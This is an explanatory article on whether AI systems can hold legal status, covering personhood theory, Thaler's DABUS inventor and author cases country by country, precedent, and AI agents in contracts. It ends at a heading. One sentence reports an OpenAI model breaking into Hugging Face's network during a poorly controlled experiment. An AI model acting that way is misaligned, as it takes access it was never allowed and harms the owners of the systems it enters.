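# Strategic litigation and the legal status of AI systems

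## Legal persons, test cases and how courts make law

Legal status is the set of rights, duties and powers that the law attaches to a thing or being. Human beings and companies can own property, make contracts and sue in their own names, but cars, dogs and computer programs cannot. Courts have so far treated artificial intelligence (AI) systems as part of the second group. Some people want to change this, wholly or in part, and a few have already gone to court to try. Strategic litigation is the practice of bringing or shaping lawsuits to change the law, beyond the result for the parties. American civil rights lawyers used it against school segregation, and animal advocates have used it, with much less success, on behalf of elephants. Whether it could work for AI systems has become a practical question because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying or signing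 with little step-by-step human direction.

In June 2025 a user in China, Mr Liang, asked a chatbot about a university and got details of a campus that does not exist. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot repeated it and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved false. Liang sued the developer. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to treat the promise as a contract, because the AI "lacks civil subject status" and so cannot make binding commitments. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) recounts a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer service chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

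Other acts done through AI systems have higher stakes. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on devices that he said his AI system DABUS had invented without him. An AI agent named Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, an experimental San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. In July 2026, during a poorly controlled experiment, an OpenAI model broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanger and Schneier observe that no person at OpenAI explicitly chose that act. A judge who hears any of these matters has to say whose act it was. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the rule by which an act done through a machine counts as the act of a particular person.

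*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes the law's old default rule for objects, which is to trace their effects back to a subject, meaning anything that can hold rights and duties. If a brake fails, the manufacturer may have to pay, and if a dog bites someone, the owner may. If the effects can't be traced to any subject, the event is an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss. The paper adds that the rule works best when people control the object and can predict what it will do, and that AI agents meet these conditions less and less.

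### The bundle

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that something either is or isn't a legal person, but the content of that status lies on a spectrum. A 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality in the usual way, as "a bundle of rights and obligations" (quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). The bundle includes owning property, entering contracts, and suing and being sued. Different kinds of legal person can have different bundles.

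A company has many legal rights and duties. It can sue, borrow, own land and sign contracts, and a court can convict it of a crime, but it cannot vote or marry. Companies also have some constitutional rights, especially in the United States, though Chesterman notes that even there they have no right against self-incrimination.

A child is a legal person from birth, but a child's rights, duties and powers differ from an adult's. A baby can inherit a fortune but cannot transfer it, and an adult has to conduct any lawsuit on the baby's behalf. Some legal systems treat young children as incapable of committing crimes. A being can therefore be a legal person while lacking most of the duties and many of the powers that usually come with that status.

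In maritime law a claimant can sue a ship itself, by name, and American court records also contain cases against 422 casks of wine (1828) and a consignment of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness" (1941). A suit against an object gives the court authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in that property. Alexander and colleagues therefore argue that these cases don't prove that courts already treat things as persons, though an advocate for AI systems might cite them for that purpose. The advocate could also quote some nineteenth-century American judges who described the ship as the offender. But the ship owns nothing, and when the court sells it, its owner bears the loss.

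The rights and obligations that make up legal personhood can be granted separately, but some depend on others. Chesterman considers giving AI systems only obligations, so that victims would have someone to sue, but notes that a defendant can pay damages only if it owns property. Rights without obligations are easier to arrange. Ecuador's constitution, for example, gives nature rights but no obligations. Chesterman writes that one could see this status as merely a way to let people sue on nature's behalf without having to show that they were injured themselves. For a campaign, this means that a modest request may imply a larger one. If it asks a court to make an AI system pay for its own mistakes, it will eventually also have to ask that the system be allowed to own money.

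### Two kinds of person, two reasons for making one

Nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Natural persons, all of whom are currently human beings, have that status because of what they are. Juridical persons, such as companies, universities, states and the United Nations, are created by law for some purpose. Alexander and colleagues describe juridical persons as "constituted by law" and natural persons as "recognized by law". A legislature can end a company's existence by dissolving it, but it could not end a woman's existence by repealing every statute that mentions her.

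The idea of the juridical person is much older than the business corporation. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, mention that it is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, who explained around 1250 how a monastery could hold rights. He called the monastery a *persona ficta*, a made-up person, and stressed that because it has no soul, its rights differ in kind from those of a human being. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, traces the idea further back, to the towns and religious bodies of Rome. Rivers are a recent addition. According to Alexander and colleagues, the legal person in such a case is strictly an organisation, run by people, that has rights and duties concerning the river, while the water itself remains a thing.

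Chesterman separates two reasons for granting AI systems legal personhood. The instrumental reason is that it would be useful, because there would be someone to blame when an AI system causes harm or to reward when it invents something. The inherent reason is that the system deserves it. He also notices that people shift from the first reason to the second. They compare AI systems to corporations, which is an instrumental argument, and then choose examples in which the machine is nearly indistinguishable from a human, which matters only if the argument is about what the system deserves.

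The two reasons call for different evidence. Someone who argues from usefulness has to show that victims go unpaid or contracts fail under the present rules, and that a new kind of person would work better than alternatives such as compulsory insurance. Someone who argues from desert has to show that the AI system has a property that makes it deserving. Hoel and Aguirre think this property must be a unified consciousness that lasts over time, and that present systems are unlikely to have it.

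Judges may also see one of the two reasons as more their business than the other, depending on their view of an old dispute about companies. On one theory, a company is a person only because the state chose to make it one. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1819 that a corporation exists "only in contemplation of law". On the rival, "realist" theory, companies are real entities before the law recognises them. A campaigner with an inherent argument needs something like the realist theory, because a court would then have an existing fact to recognise. If personhood is purely a grant, a judge can fairly reply that the campaigner should ask the legislature. Chesterman reports that the realist view is more popular with theorists and sociologists than with judges and legislators, and that in practice recognition remains "in the gift of the State".

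Chesterman (2026) concludes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He thinks existing liability rules can cope, and he fears that companies would use artificial persons to deflect blame. Alexander and colleagues worry instead about what happens if courts go on classing very advanced systems as objects. They expect convoluted rulings and conflicts between different areas of law, for instance when people try to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. The disagreement is mostly about the future, since Alexander and colleagues concede that courts may be able to manage today's copyright and liability cases without any new kind of legal person. That concession weakens the argument for filing a test case this year.

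### Four things a lawsuit could ask for

Few lawsuits ask a court to declare an AI system a legal person for all purposes. Most make one of four narrower requests.

An inventor or author is the person whom patent or copyright law credits with making an invention or a work. Ownership usually begins with that person, though it often passes straight to an employer. A contracting party is bound by an agreement and can enforce it. Trading algorithms that make deals with one another are tools, and the firms that run them are the parties. A liable entity is one that a court can order to compensate a victim or can punish for a crime. *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (Legal Cheek, 2025) quotes the Law Commission's statement that AI systems at present "can neither be sued or prosecuted". A rights-holder has claims of its own that others must respect, such as a claim to speak or not to be destroyed,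 and a court protects those claims for the holder's sake.

These requests involve different parts of the bundle of rights and duties that make up legal personhood. Being named as an inventor requires very few of them; a child can be an inventor. A party to a contract needs property, because otherwise its promises are worthless to the other side. An entity that can be held liable also needs property. A rights-holder might own nothing, but someone must be able to go to court on its behalf. Winning one request therefore does not secure the others, although lawyers will cite the win in later cases.

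### How a ruling becomes law for other people

A judgment settles a dispute between the parties. It becomes law for everyone else through precedent, the practice under which a past ruling binds or may persuade later courts. Only the holding, the answer to the legal question that decided the case, can bind later courts. Anything else the judges wrote, about cases not before them or questions they did not need to answer, is a passing remark (*obiter dictum*), which later judges may find helpful but are free to ignore.

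Thaler's British case shows the difference. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his appeal, holding that only a natural person can be an inventor under patent law and that DABUS "is not a person at all" (Insurance Journal, 2023). The judges added that they were not concerned with the broader question of whether advances made by an autonomous machine can be patentable, so the holding covers only who can be an inventor under one Act of Parliament. Thaler also had not asked the court to make DABUS a legal person; he wanted the patents for himself, with DABUS named as the inventor. A later campaigner could say that nobody has yet argued for an AI system's legal personhood, and an opponent could answer that the judges thought the matter too obvious to need argument.

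The force of a ruling depends on the court's rank as much as on what the ruling says. A trial court hears evidence and decides what happened, and its rulings on law usually carry little weight beyond the case. Appeal courts mostly leave the facts alone and decide what the law is, and their holdings bind the courts below them in the same system. A supreme court's holdings bind all the courts under it until it overrules them, which it rarely does. Thaler's claim went through every level. According to Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules*, the patent office refused him, the High Court agreed with the office, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in September 2021 over a dissent. If he had stopped at the patent office, he would have lost his patents without making any law, but his appeals led to a Supreme Court ruling that binds every British court.

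A ruling can persuade courts outside its own legal system but cannot bind them, so a Canadian judge may consider the British decision and disagree with it. In civil law countries such as France and Germany, judges work mainly from codes, and earlier rulings guide them but in most cases do not formally bind them. Commentators should therefore be cautious about relying on the better-known AI cases. The Hangzhou ruling comes from a trial-level court in a system where such rulings do not bind other judges. Air Canada lost before a small-claims tribunal. A Munich court's order of May 2026, which held Google responsible for a false AI-written summary about two publishers, was provisional. All three decisions rejected the idea that an AI system can answer to the victim in the company's place or make promises in its own right. A judge elsewhere might well find that agreement persuasive but would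 not have to follow it.

Precedent also gives the parties reasons to behave strategically. A company that expects many similar claims can settle the one most likely to produce a ruling against it, so a campaigner who wants that ruling has to find a claimant who will refuse to settle.

### Who can undo a ruling

What a victory is worth depends on the kind of law the court applied, because that determines who can reverse it.

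Some legal statuses depend on the wording of a statute. In Thaler's case, the judges had to decide what "inventor" means in the Patents Act 1977, and the text limited the answers they could give. If Parliament dislikes their answer, it can amend the Act by an ordinary vote to widen or narrow the meaning.

Other statuses rest on common law, the body of rules that judges in England, the United States and similar systems have built up case by case, including much of the law of contract and negligence. Judges can extend these rules to new facts themselves. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement expects courts to adapt existing doctrines incrementally, by analogy. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert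 group behind the statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the drafters think the common law of negligence can stretch to cover AI, but see a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. This statute makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it applies to "goods", which probably don't include an AI system that is purely software, so covering such systems may take new legislation.

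The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is not itself law, and the taskforce, which exists to promote English law, has some reason to find that law adequate. Freshfields summarises the statement's premise as being that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. The statement lists Ryan Abbott, who led Thaler's legal team, among the experts its drafters consulted.

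A legislature can override common law too, by passing a statute. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, and a judge in one of those states could not develop the common law to recognize it.

Constitutional rulings are much harder to undo. If the US Supreme Court decides that the Constitution protects something, neither Congress nor a state can remove that protection by ordinary statute. Opponents must wait for the Court to overrule itself or secure a constitutional amendment, which must be proposed by two thirds of both houses of Congress (or by a convention that two thirds of the states call for) and ratified by three quarters of the states. AI companies have begun to plead the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, in defence of what their chatbots write, and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour would be similarly hard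 to reverse. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a determined government there could reverse anything a campaigner won in court.

Legislatures can grant legal status as well as remove it, and on AI they are currently more willing to experiment than the courts. Delaware, where more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has a draft law for a new type of company with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. Nobody had introduced it in the state's General Assembly when Quinn wrote in November 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Delaware AIC* that the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all under a regulator's supervision. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" in which human shareholders are optional. Stanciuc (2026) found in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*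 that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

Both are juridical persons created to serve practical ends, and both illustrate how a legislature can choose a legal person's rights and duties one by one and add a register, a supervisor or a human guarantor. A court mostly cannot do this, because a judge has one dispute to decide and must accept or reject the claim the parties brought.

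### Litigation as a campaign

People who want to change the law through the courts look for a test case, a lawsuit whose facts present the legal question favourably, and try to keep side issues out of it. Thaler's case is a good example because he insisted that no human had contributed to the inventions, which ruled out the easy solution of naming himself as the inventor.

Besides the choice of case, almost every campaign involves three decisions. The first is which court, registry or country to bring the claim in. The second is the order of the cases, since an early win on a small point can support a larger claim later, and an early loss can block it. The third is how to respond to backlash, a political or legal reaction that leaves the cause worse off than before. Thaler and his lawyers filed the same claim in many countries at about the same time. This gave them many chances of finding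 a sympathetic forum but little control over the order of the cases, because judges in one country could read earlier refusals from others. After the British courts rejected the claim, only Parliament could change the law there.

Where a case is brought could matter more for AI systems than it did for many earlier causes. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave them some kind of legal personality, others would probably recognise it, much as they recognise one another's companies. A single success in a small jurisdiction might then lead to recognition in other countries.

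As of early December 2026, no court is known to have recognised an AI system as a legal person. A 2025 survey by Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems were classed as objects wherever the law had ruled on the matter, and Baeyaert found that the European Union, the United States and China all regulated the people and companies behind AI without making AI a legal person. The apparent exceptions did not come from courts. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia, which Chesterman dismisses as a gimmick. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but that status never became law. In 2025 the Law Commission said it was "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical”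 option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission also thought people would increasingly consider the option if the technology moved quickly enough.

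## Asking for AI to be named as inventor or author

Thaler's two patent applications naming DABUS are part of a larger campaign. He also asked the US Copyright Office to record another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who also practises in Los Angeles, leads the litigation under the name Artificial Inventor Project. The project's *Team* page lists lawyers in countries including Canada and Japan, all working without pay. No other coordinated campaign on the legal status of AI has produced rulings in so many countries.

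### The design of the test

Thaler filed the two patent applications in Britain in October and November 2018. One is for a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with pits and bulges that let containers lock together. The other is for a beacon that flickers in an unusual pattern to attract attention in an emergency. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the campaign's own account, explains that Britain came first because its patent office will give an early view on whether an invention is new and not obvious before it considers who made it. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor in July 2019, after both inventions had passed. The lawyers then combined the two applications into one international application and used it to file in 18 jurisdictions.

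Thaler's patent applications identified no human inventor, stated that his AI system, DABUS, had conceived the inventions by itself, and claimed the patents for Thaler because he owned DABUS. Examiners therefore had to address whether an AI system could be an inventor. Patent offices rarely investigate such statements, and Lord Kitchin, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), noted that nobody had investigated whether DABUS produced the inventions. The judges assumed that it had. The American patent office did not challenge Thaler's account either. The rulings therefore address the legal consequences if a machine invents something alone, and are not evidence that DABUS did so.

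Thaler made a similar claim in copyright. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he applied in May 2019 to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine as author and himself as claimant, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine".

The project accepts that DABUS has no rights. If Thaler had won everywhere, DABUS would be listed as an inventor on 18 registers, but it would own nothing and could not sue anyone who copied the container.

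### Results by country

The first results were good for Thaler. South Africa accepted the patent, with DABUS as inventor, on 28 July 2021, according to Mondaq's *AI inventor coming to Canada maybe not*. South Africa checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements, not whether the invention deserves a patent. The project's lawyers stress that naming the inventor is one of those requirements. Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* counters that the office does not examine inventorship in international applications, and calls the significance of the grant "overblown". On either account, no official gave reasons that a judge elsewhere could adopt. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Federal Circuit dealt with the grant in three sentences, observing that the South African office had not been interpreting the American statute.

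About a week after the South African grant, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that an AI system could be an inventor and found that Thaler, as its owner, had the clearest claim to the patent. This is the only known judgment in favour of a machine inventor. An enlarged bench of the same court reversed it less than nine months later. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, as Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* records.

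After that, Thaler lost almost everywhere he asked for DABUS to be named as inventor. Okumura (2025), in *No AI Inventors*, reports that Japan's Intellectual Property High Court fully upheld the refusal there. In Canada, the Patent Appeal Board found no proper inventor and no valid transfer of rights to Thaler. Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board says AI cannot be an inventor* notes that this decision is not binding law, though examiners will probably follow it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either the American patent case, covered in Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*, or the copyright case, covered in Mills (2026), *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Such a refusal sets no precedent and leaves the lower court's ruling in force. Several of the other dates below come from the list of national rulings in the European Patent Office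 appeal board's decision, *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Date | Decision | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 28 July 2021 | Office accepted DABUS as inventor | No court case | Mondaq |
| Australia | 2021 | Single judge accepted DABUS as inventor | Full court reversed, 13 April 2022; High Court declined the case | The Artificial Inventor Project; European Patent Office |
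| European Patent Office | 21 December 2021 | Board held that a machine cannot be an inventor | Board rejected Thaler's attempt to name himself, 5 February 2026 | UK Supreme Court; European Patent Office |
| United States (patents) | 5 August 2022 | Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human | Supreme Court declined the case, 24 April 2023 | Federal Circuit; Managing IP |
| New Zealand | 17 March 2023 | High Court upheld refusal | Appeal pending in March 2026 | European Patent Office; The Artificial Inventor Project |
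| United Kingdom | 20 December 2023 | Supreme Court held that an inventor must be human | High Court rejected Thaler's attempt to name himself, 1 September 2025 | UK Supreme Court; European Patent Office |
| South Korea | 16 May 2024 | Seoul High Court upheld refusal | Appeal pending in March 2026 | European Patent Office; The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Germany | 11 June 2024 | Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor and let Thaler name himself | Application went back for examination | European Patent Office; The Artificial Inventor Project |
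| Japan | 30 January 2025 | Intellectual Property High Court upheld refusal | No further appeal possible | Okumura; The Artificial Inventor Project |
| United States (copyright) | 18 March 2025 | D.C. Circuit held that an author must be human | Supreme Court declined the case, 2 March 2026 | D.C. Circuit; Mills |
| Canada | 5 June 2025 | Patent Appeal Board refused the application | Thaler appealed to the Federal Court, 5 December 2025 | Mondaq; Mondaq |
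| Switzerland | 26 June 2025 | Federal Administrative Court required a human inventor and let Thaler name himself | Patent office did not appeal | European Patent Office; The Artificial Inventor Project |

The project's March 2026 account also lists final refusals in Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, pending appeals in China and Brazil, and applications awaiting examination in India and Singapore. It counts both Germany and Switzerland as successes, along with South Africa. Thaler won in Germany and Switzerland, but not on the claim the campaign set out to test, that an AI can be named as inventor.

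### What "inventor" and "author" mean

The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, based its decision on the statute and declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the thing in question. The Act does not define "individual", so Judge Stark turned to ordinary usage and to an earlier Supreme Court decision, which held that the word in a statute means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. He found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear to what they believe about the invention, and Thaler had submitted that statement on DABUS's behalf.

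Thaler pointed to another section of the Act, which promises a patent to "whoever" invents something new, and argued that elsewhere in the Act "whoever" includes companies. Judge Stark answered that companies can infringe a patent even though they cannot invent anything, and that "whoever" invents must still meet the definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on a provision that the way an invention was made should not affect whether it is patentable. The court read that provision as being about whether an invention was obvious, not about who can be an inventor.

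The British statute instead defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and in ordinary speech one might say that a machine devised something. Lord Kitchin thought the surrounding scheme allowed only one reading, that an inventor is a natural person. Under that scheme, inventors have a right to be mentioned in the patent, and anyone else who wants the patent must trace a claim back to them. The European board reached a similar result from the rule that the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, who must therefore have legal capacity. Applicants also have to give the inventor's family name, given names and place of residence.

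In copyright the judges had even less guidance, because the US Copyright Act does not define "author". Judge Millett of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, inferred the meaning from the Act's provisions about authors. Authors own the copyright as soon as the work exists, so they must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's spouse and children inherit some of the rights. The Act also refers to authors' signatures, nationalities, homes and intentions, while it mentions machines only as tools.

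Judge Millett conceded that many human authors lack one or another of these features, and gave the example of married American women in the nineteenth century, who could be authors although the law forbade them to own their copyrights. Her argument depends on the features taken together. History also supports it, since the Copyright Office adopted its human-author rule in 1973 and Congress kept the word "author" when it passed the current Copyright Act three years later.

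A legislature could reverse these rulings, except possibly the one on US copyright. The Copyright Office also argued that the US Constitution requires a human author, and the D.C. Circuit left that question open. If a later court agrees with the office, Congress could not give copyright to a work without a human author.

### Why owning the machine was not enough

Thaler could in principle win the patent even if he lost the argument that DABUS should be named as inventor. In Britain, he argued that he was entitled to the patent because he owned DABUS. Under the Patents Act 1977, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone (such as an employer) who, by a rule of law or an agreement, owned the invention when it was made, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Thaler relied on the rule of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf.

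Lord Kitchin objected that everybody on the statutory list takes the patent through an inventor, and on Thaler's own account there wasn't one. He also objected that accession concerns physical things that come from other physical things, whereas DABUS had produced concepts. He gave little explanation for limiting the rule to physical things, and the project's lawyers give counterexamples, such as the bitcoin that a mining computer earns for its owner. But only one person at a time can control a bitcoin or keep a calf in a field, while any number of people can have the same idea. Someone who wants to stop others from using an idea needs a patent, and the Act determines who gets one.

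Thaler also tried to acquire rights by transfer from DABUS, filing a document in the United States that purported to assign the machine's rights to him. The British hearing officer's reasoning ruled out any such claim, because DABUS had no rights to transfer and no power to transfer anything.

Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, agreed that DABUS could never be an inventor but would have let the applications go ahead. He thought that an applicant only has to state honestly who he believes devised the invention and how he claims the right to it, and that it is not the patent office's job to check whether the claim is sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this view before the Supreme Court. Lord Kitchin agreed that the office should not investigate plausible statements of fact, but held that it can reject a statement that is obviously defective. The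 office had no facts to investigate in this case, because it accepted that Thaler owned DABUS and the only issue was whether owning it was legally enough to give him the right to the inventions.

American copyright law offered Thaler a more promising analogy. When an employee creates something at work, the employer counts as the author, even if the employer is a company, so the law already has authors that aren't human. The Copyright Office's review board replied that Thaler had no contract with the Creativity Machine. In court the argument failed for a more basic reason. According to Reed Smith's *DC Circuit affirms AI cannot be author under Copyright Act*, the human-authorship requirement applies to works made for hire as much as to any others. The trial judge had similarly reasoned that the picture was never eligible for copyright, so the machine had nothing to pass on.

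### Naming the person who used the machine

The campaign's lawyers argue that the law should change because patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to build and use inventive systems, publish results they might otherwise keep secret, and pay to bring the inventions to market. The last point matters most in medicine, where the main cost of a new drug is clinical testing rather than discovery. If nobody can patent a drug, there may be no one willing to pay for its trials, even if a machine discovered it cheaply. The lawyers also think it unfair to human inventors when someone takes credit for work that a machine did.

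Judge Stark called these policy arguments "speculative". A better reply is that the incentive remains, because the person who used the AI system can usually be named as the inventor or author. Lord Kitchin wrote that if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different". Judge Millett wrote that the human-author rule does not prevent copyright in works that people make with AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the rule's practical effect will be "thin".

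The strength of this reply depends on what the law requires of the person named, which varies by country. The German Federal Court of Justice held that a human contribution of any type or intensity is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success. An applicant there can name himself and add that he induced an AI system to generate the invention, because the addition has no legal effect. The Swiss court found that Thaler had done enough by helping to provide the data and the training and by recognising that the output was an invention. Under rules like these, the incentive argument gives little reason to recognise machine inventors. American law requires the inventor to have conceived the invention, so a machine's owner who contributed no idea cannot truthfully claim to be the inventor. The project's lawyers point out that a false claim can bring criminal penalties there. Their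 argument still applies to American inventions that no human conceived, though its importance depends on how many of those there are.

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler tried an easier claim. He filed a new form naming himself as the inventor in a divisional application, which is one split off from an earlier application, but he still stated that DABUS had conceived the invention. The High Court held that the form was obviously defective. NIPC Law's *The End of DABUS?* (2025) reports that the judge refused permission to appeal in November 2025.

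Thaler had more encouragement at the European Patent Office. In 2021 the board that rejected DABUS as inventor remarked that it knew of no case law preventing a machine's user or owner from naming himself as inventor. Thaler did so, but attached an addendum stating that a machine conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The examiners found the papers contradictory. At the hearing they twice invited him to file a new version, and he declined. He did not submit a form with only his name until January 2026, three weeks before his appeal hearing. The board refused to consider it because he could have filed it much earlier.

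The board did say that a person can in principle be named as the inventor of an AI-generated invention, and it confirmed that the office does not verify whether a named inventor really made the invention. An applicant who does not mention the AI's role may therefore succeed where Thaler, who disclosed it, failed. That supports the project's complaint about transparency, though the German ruling suggests that a more carefully worded note about the AI's role might not harm an application. Awkwardly for Thaler, he won in Switzerland partly because the court found that he had recognised the invention, while his European papers said that DABUS had identified what was new about it.

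### Current guidance on human contribution

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued revised guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software, and requires a human to have conceived the invention. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) summarises an alert about the guidance by the law firm Nixon Peabody. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Stating a desired result or carrying out steps that take only ordinary skill is not enough.

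In the firm's example from cancer research, a scientist gives an AI system gene data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet specified conditions. The prompt itself is then good evidence of conception. A scientist who asks for possible treatments in all available cancer data lacks that evidence and would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. The guidance does not bind courts, and judges have yet to rule on it. The firm expects defendants in infringement cases to argue that no human conceived the invention. It also warns, citing the case *Fortress Iron*, that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims to which people did contribute. A law firm benefits when clients worry about this, but its advice to keep records of prompts and human decisions takes little effort to follow.

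The US Copyright Office will not register a work that a machine produced without creative input from a human author. According to Mills, in its best-known decision on a mixed work, *Zarya of the Dawn*, the office protected the text and the arrangement, which a human had selected, but not the AI-generated images. Selecting and modifying the output counts as a human contribution, but prompts alone do not. A detailed prompt might therefore help prove that someone invented a device, but not that they authored a picture. A researcher interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* doubted that anyone can say how much a user's prompt contributes to the output.

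European applicants face a lighter check. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* confirms that they must clearly identify at least one human inventor, and the 2026 board declined to decide how much that person must have done.

### What the concession gained and cost

Thaler isolated the legal question he wanted answered by conceding that no human had contributed, and judges in several countries answered it. Lawrence Lessig, a prominent American legal scholar, was among those who filed briefs supporting the petition to the US Supreme Court in the patent case.

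This left Thaler with no fallback. In the copyright case, he argued before the trial judge that he should count as the author because he had instructed and directed the machine. He had told the Copyright Office the opposite, so the courts held that he had waived the argument. Anderson Kill's *Artificial Intelligence and The Law* (2026) suggests that if he had named himself from the start, the D.C. Circuit might have reasoned as the Supreme Court did in 1884, when it allowed copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed and arranged the subject. Such a ruling would have been useful to many more people, because a great many applicants want to know how much they have to do, while very few insist that they did nothing. Sookman (2025) complains that Thaler's "futile efforts" have not helped to show how much is enough. Lenczner Slaght (2025) reports that Thaler wants a declaration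 in Canada that DABUS is a valid inventor, but winning it would still leave open how much human input turns an AI system's output into a human invention.

The losses set binding but narrow precedents. The Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole United States, so its decision binds every American trial court on who can be an inventor. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds only the federal trial court in Washington, although the Copyright Office applies the same rule to applicants everywhere. The Federal Circuit expressly did not address inventions that people make with AI assistance. According to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*, both American rulings leave future cases to decide how much human involvement is necessary.

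No legislature is known to have admitted machine inventors as a result of the campaign, but officials did pay attention. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) describes a Japanese government programme on intellectual property that followed the ruling there. A patent committee at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives DABUS its own section in a document on AI and inventorship. The American guidance is harder to credit to Thaler, since offices would have needed rules on human contribution anyway once ordinary applicants began using AI. The clearest legal change he can claim is in Germany and Switzerland, where the owner of an AI system can now be named as the inventor of what it generates, which benefits owners but doesn't change the legal status of the systems.

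Later campaigners who want rights for AI systems will also have to deal with some of the language in these judgments. Judge Millett wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." This was one of seven clues she used to interpret the word "author", none of them decisive alone. Thaler's claim had given him no reason to offer evidence against it. Judge Stark was more careful. He declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, and said only that nothing in the record showed that one could.

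## Asking for AI agents to be parties to contracts

Unlike an inventor, a party to a contract needs money. Suppose a fan manufacturer lets an AI agent buy its motors. The company needs 1,000 motors at $20 each, but the agent orders 10,000 and the supplier accepts. The bill is $200,000 instead of $20,000, and the company refuses to pay.

Under the present rule the software is the company's tool, so the order counts as the company's own, as if its purchasing director had typed an extra zero. The company owes $200,000 unless contract law excuses the mistake. American courts can excuse a one-sided mistake if the other party knew or had reason to know of it. A supplier that had received an order for 1,000 motors every month for three years would have had reason to ask, though a new supplier probably wouldn't.

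Agency law, which governs people who act for others, could lead to a different result. A human employee told to buy no more than 1,000 motors would have lacked actual authority to place the order. He might still have had apparent authority, for instance if the company had paid for earlier orders of that size and so led the supplier to trust him. If he had neither, the company would owe nothing unless it later approved the order, and the supplier would have to claim its loss from the employee. If these rules applied to software, the company would sometimes owe nothing and the supplier would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency (2006), an influential summary of the case law, avoids this by classing programs as instruments of the people who use them. Calling software an "AI agent", a term from computer science, does not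 make it an agent in the legal sense.

If the AI system were the buyer, it would own 10,000 motors and owe $200,000, and the fan company would owe nothing. The supplier could collect only whatever money the system had. A careful supplier would therefore ask the fan company for a guarantee, which would return the risk to the company. Without a guarantee, the fan company would benefit most, because it would no longer pay for its agent's mistakes.

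### Valid contracts without a new person

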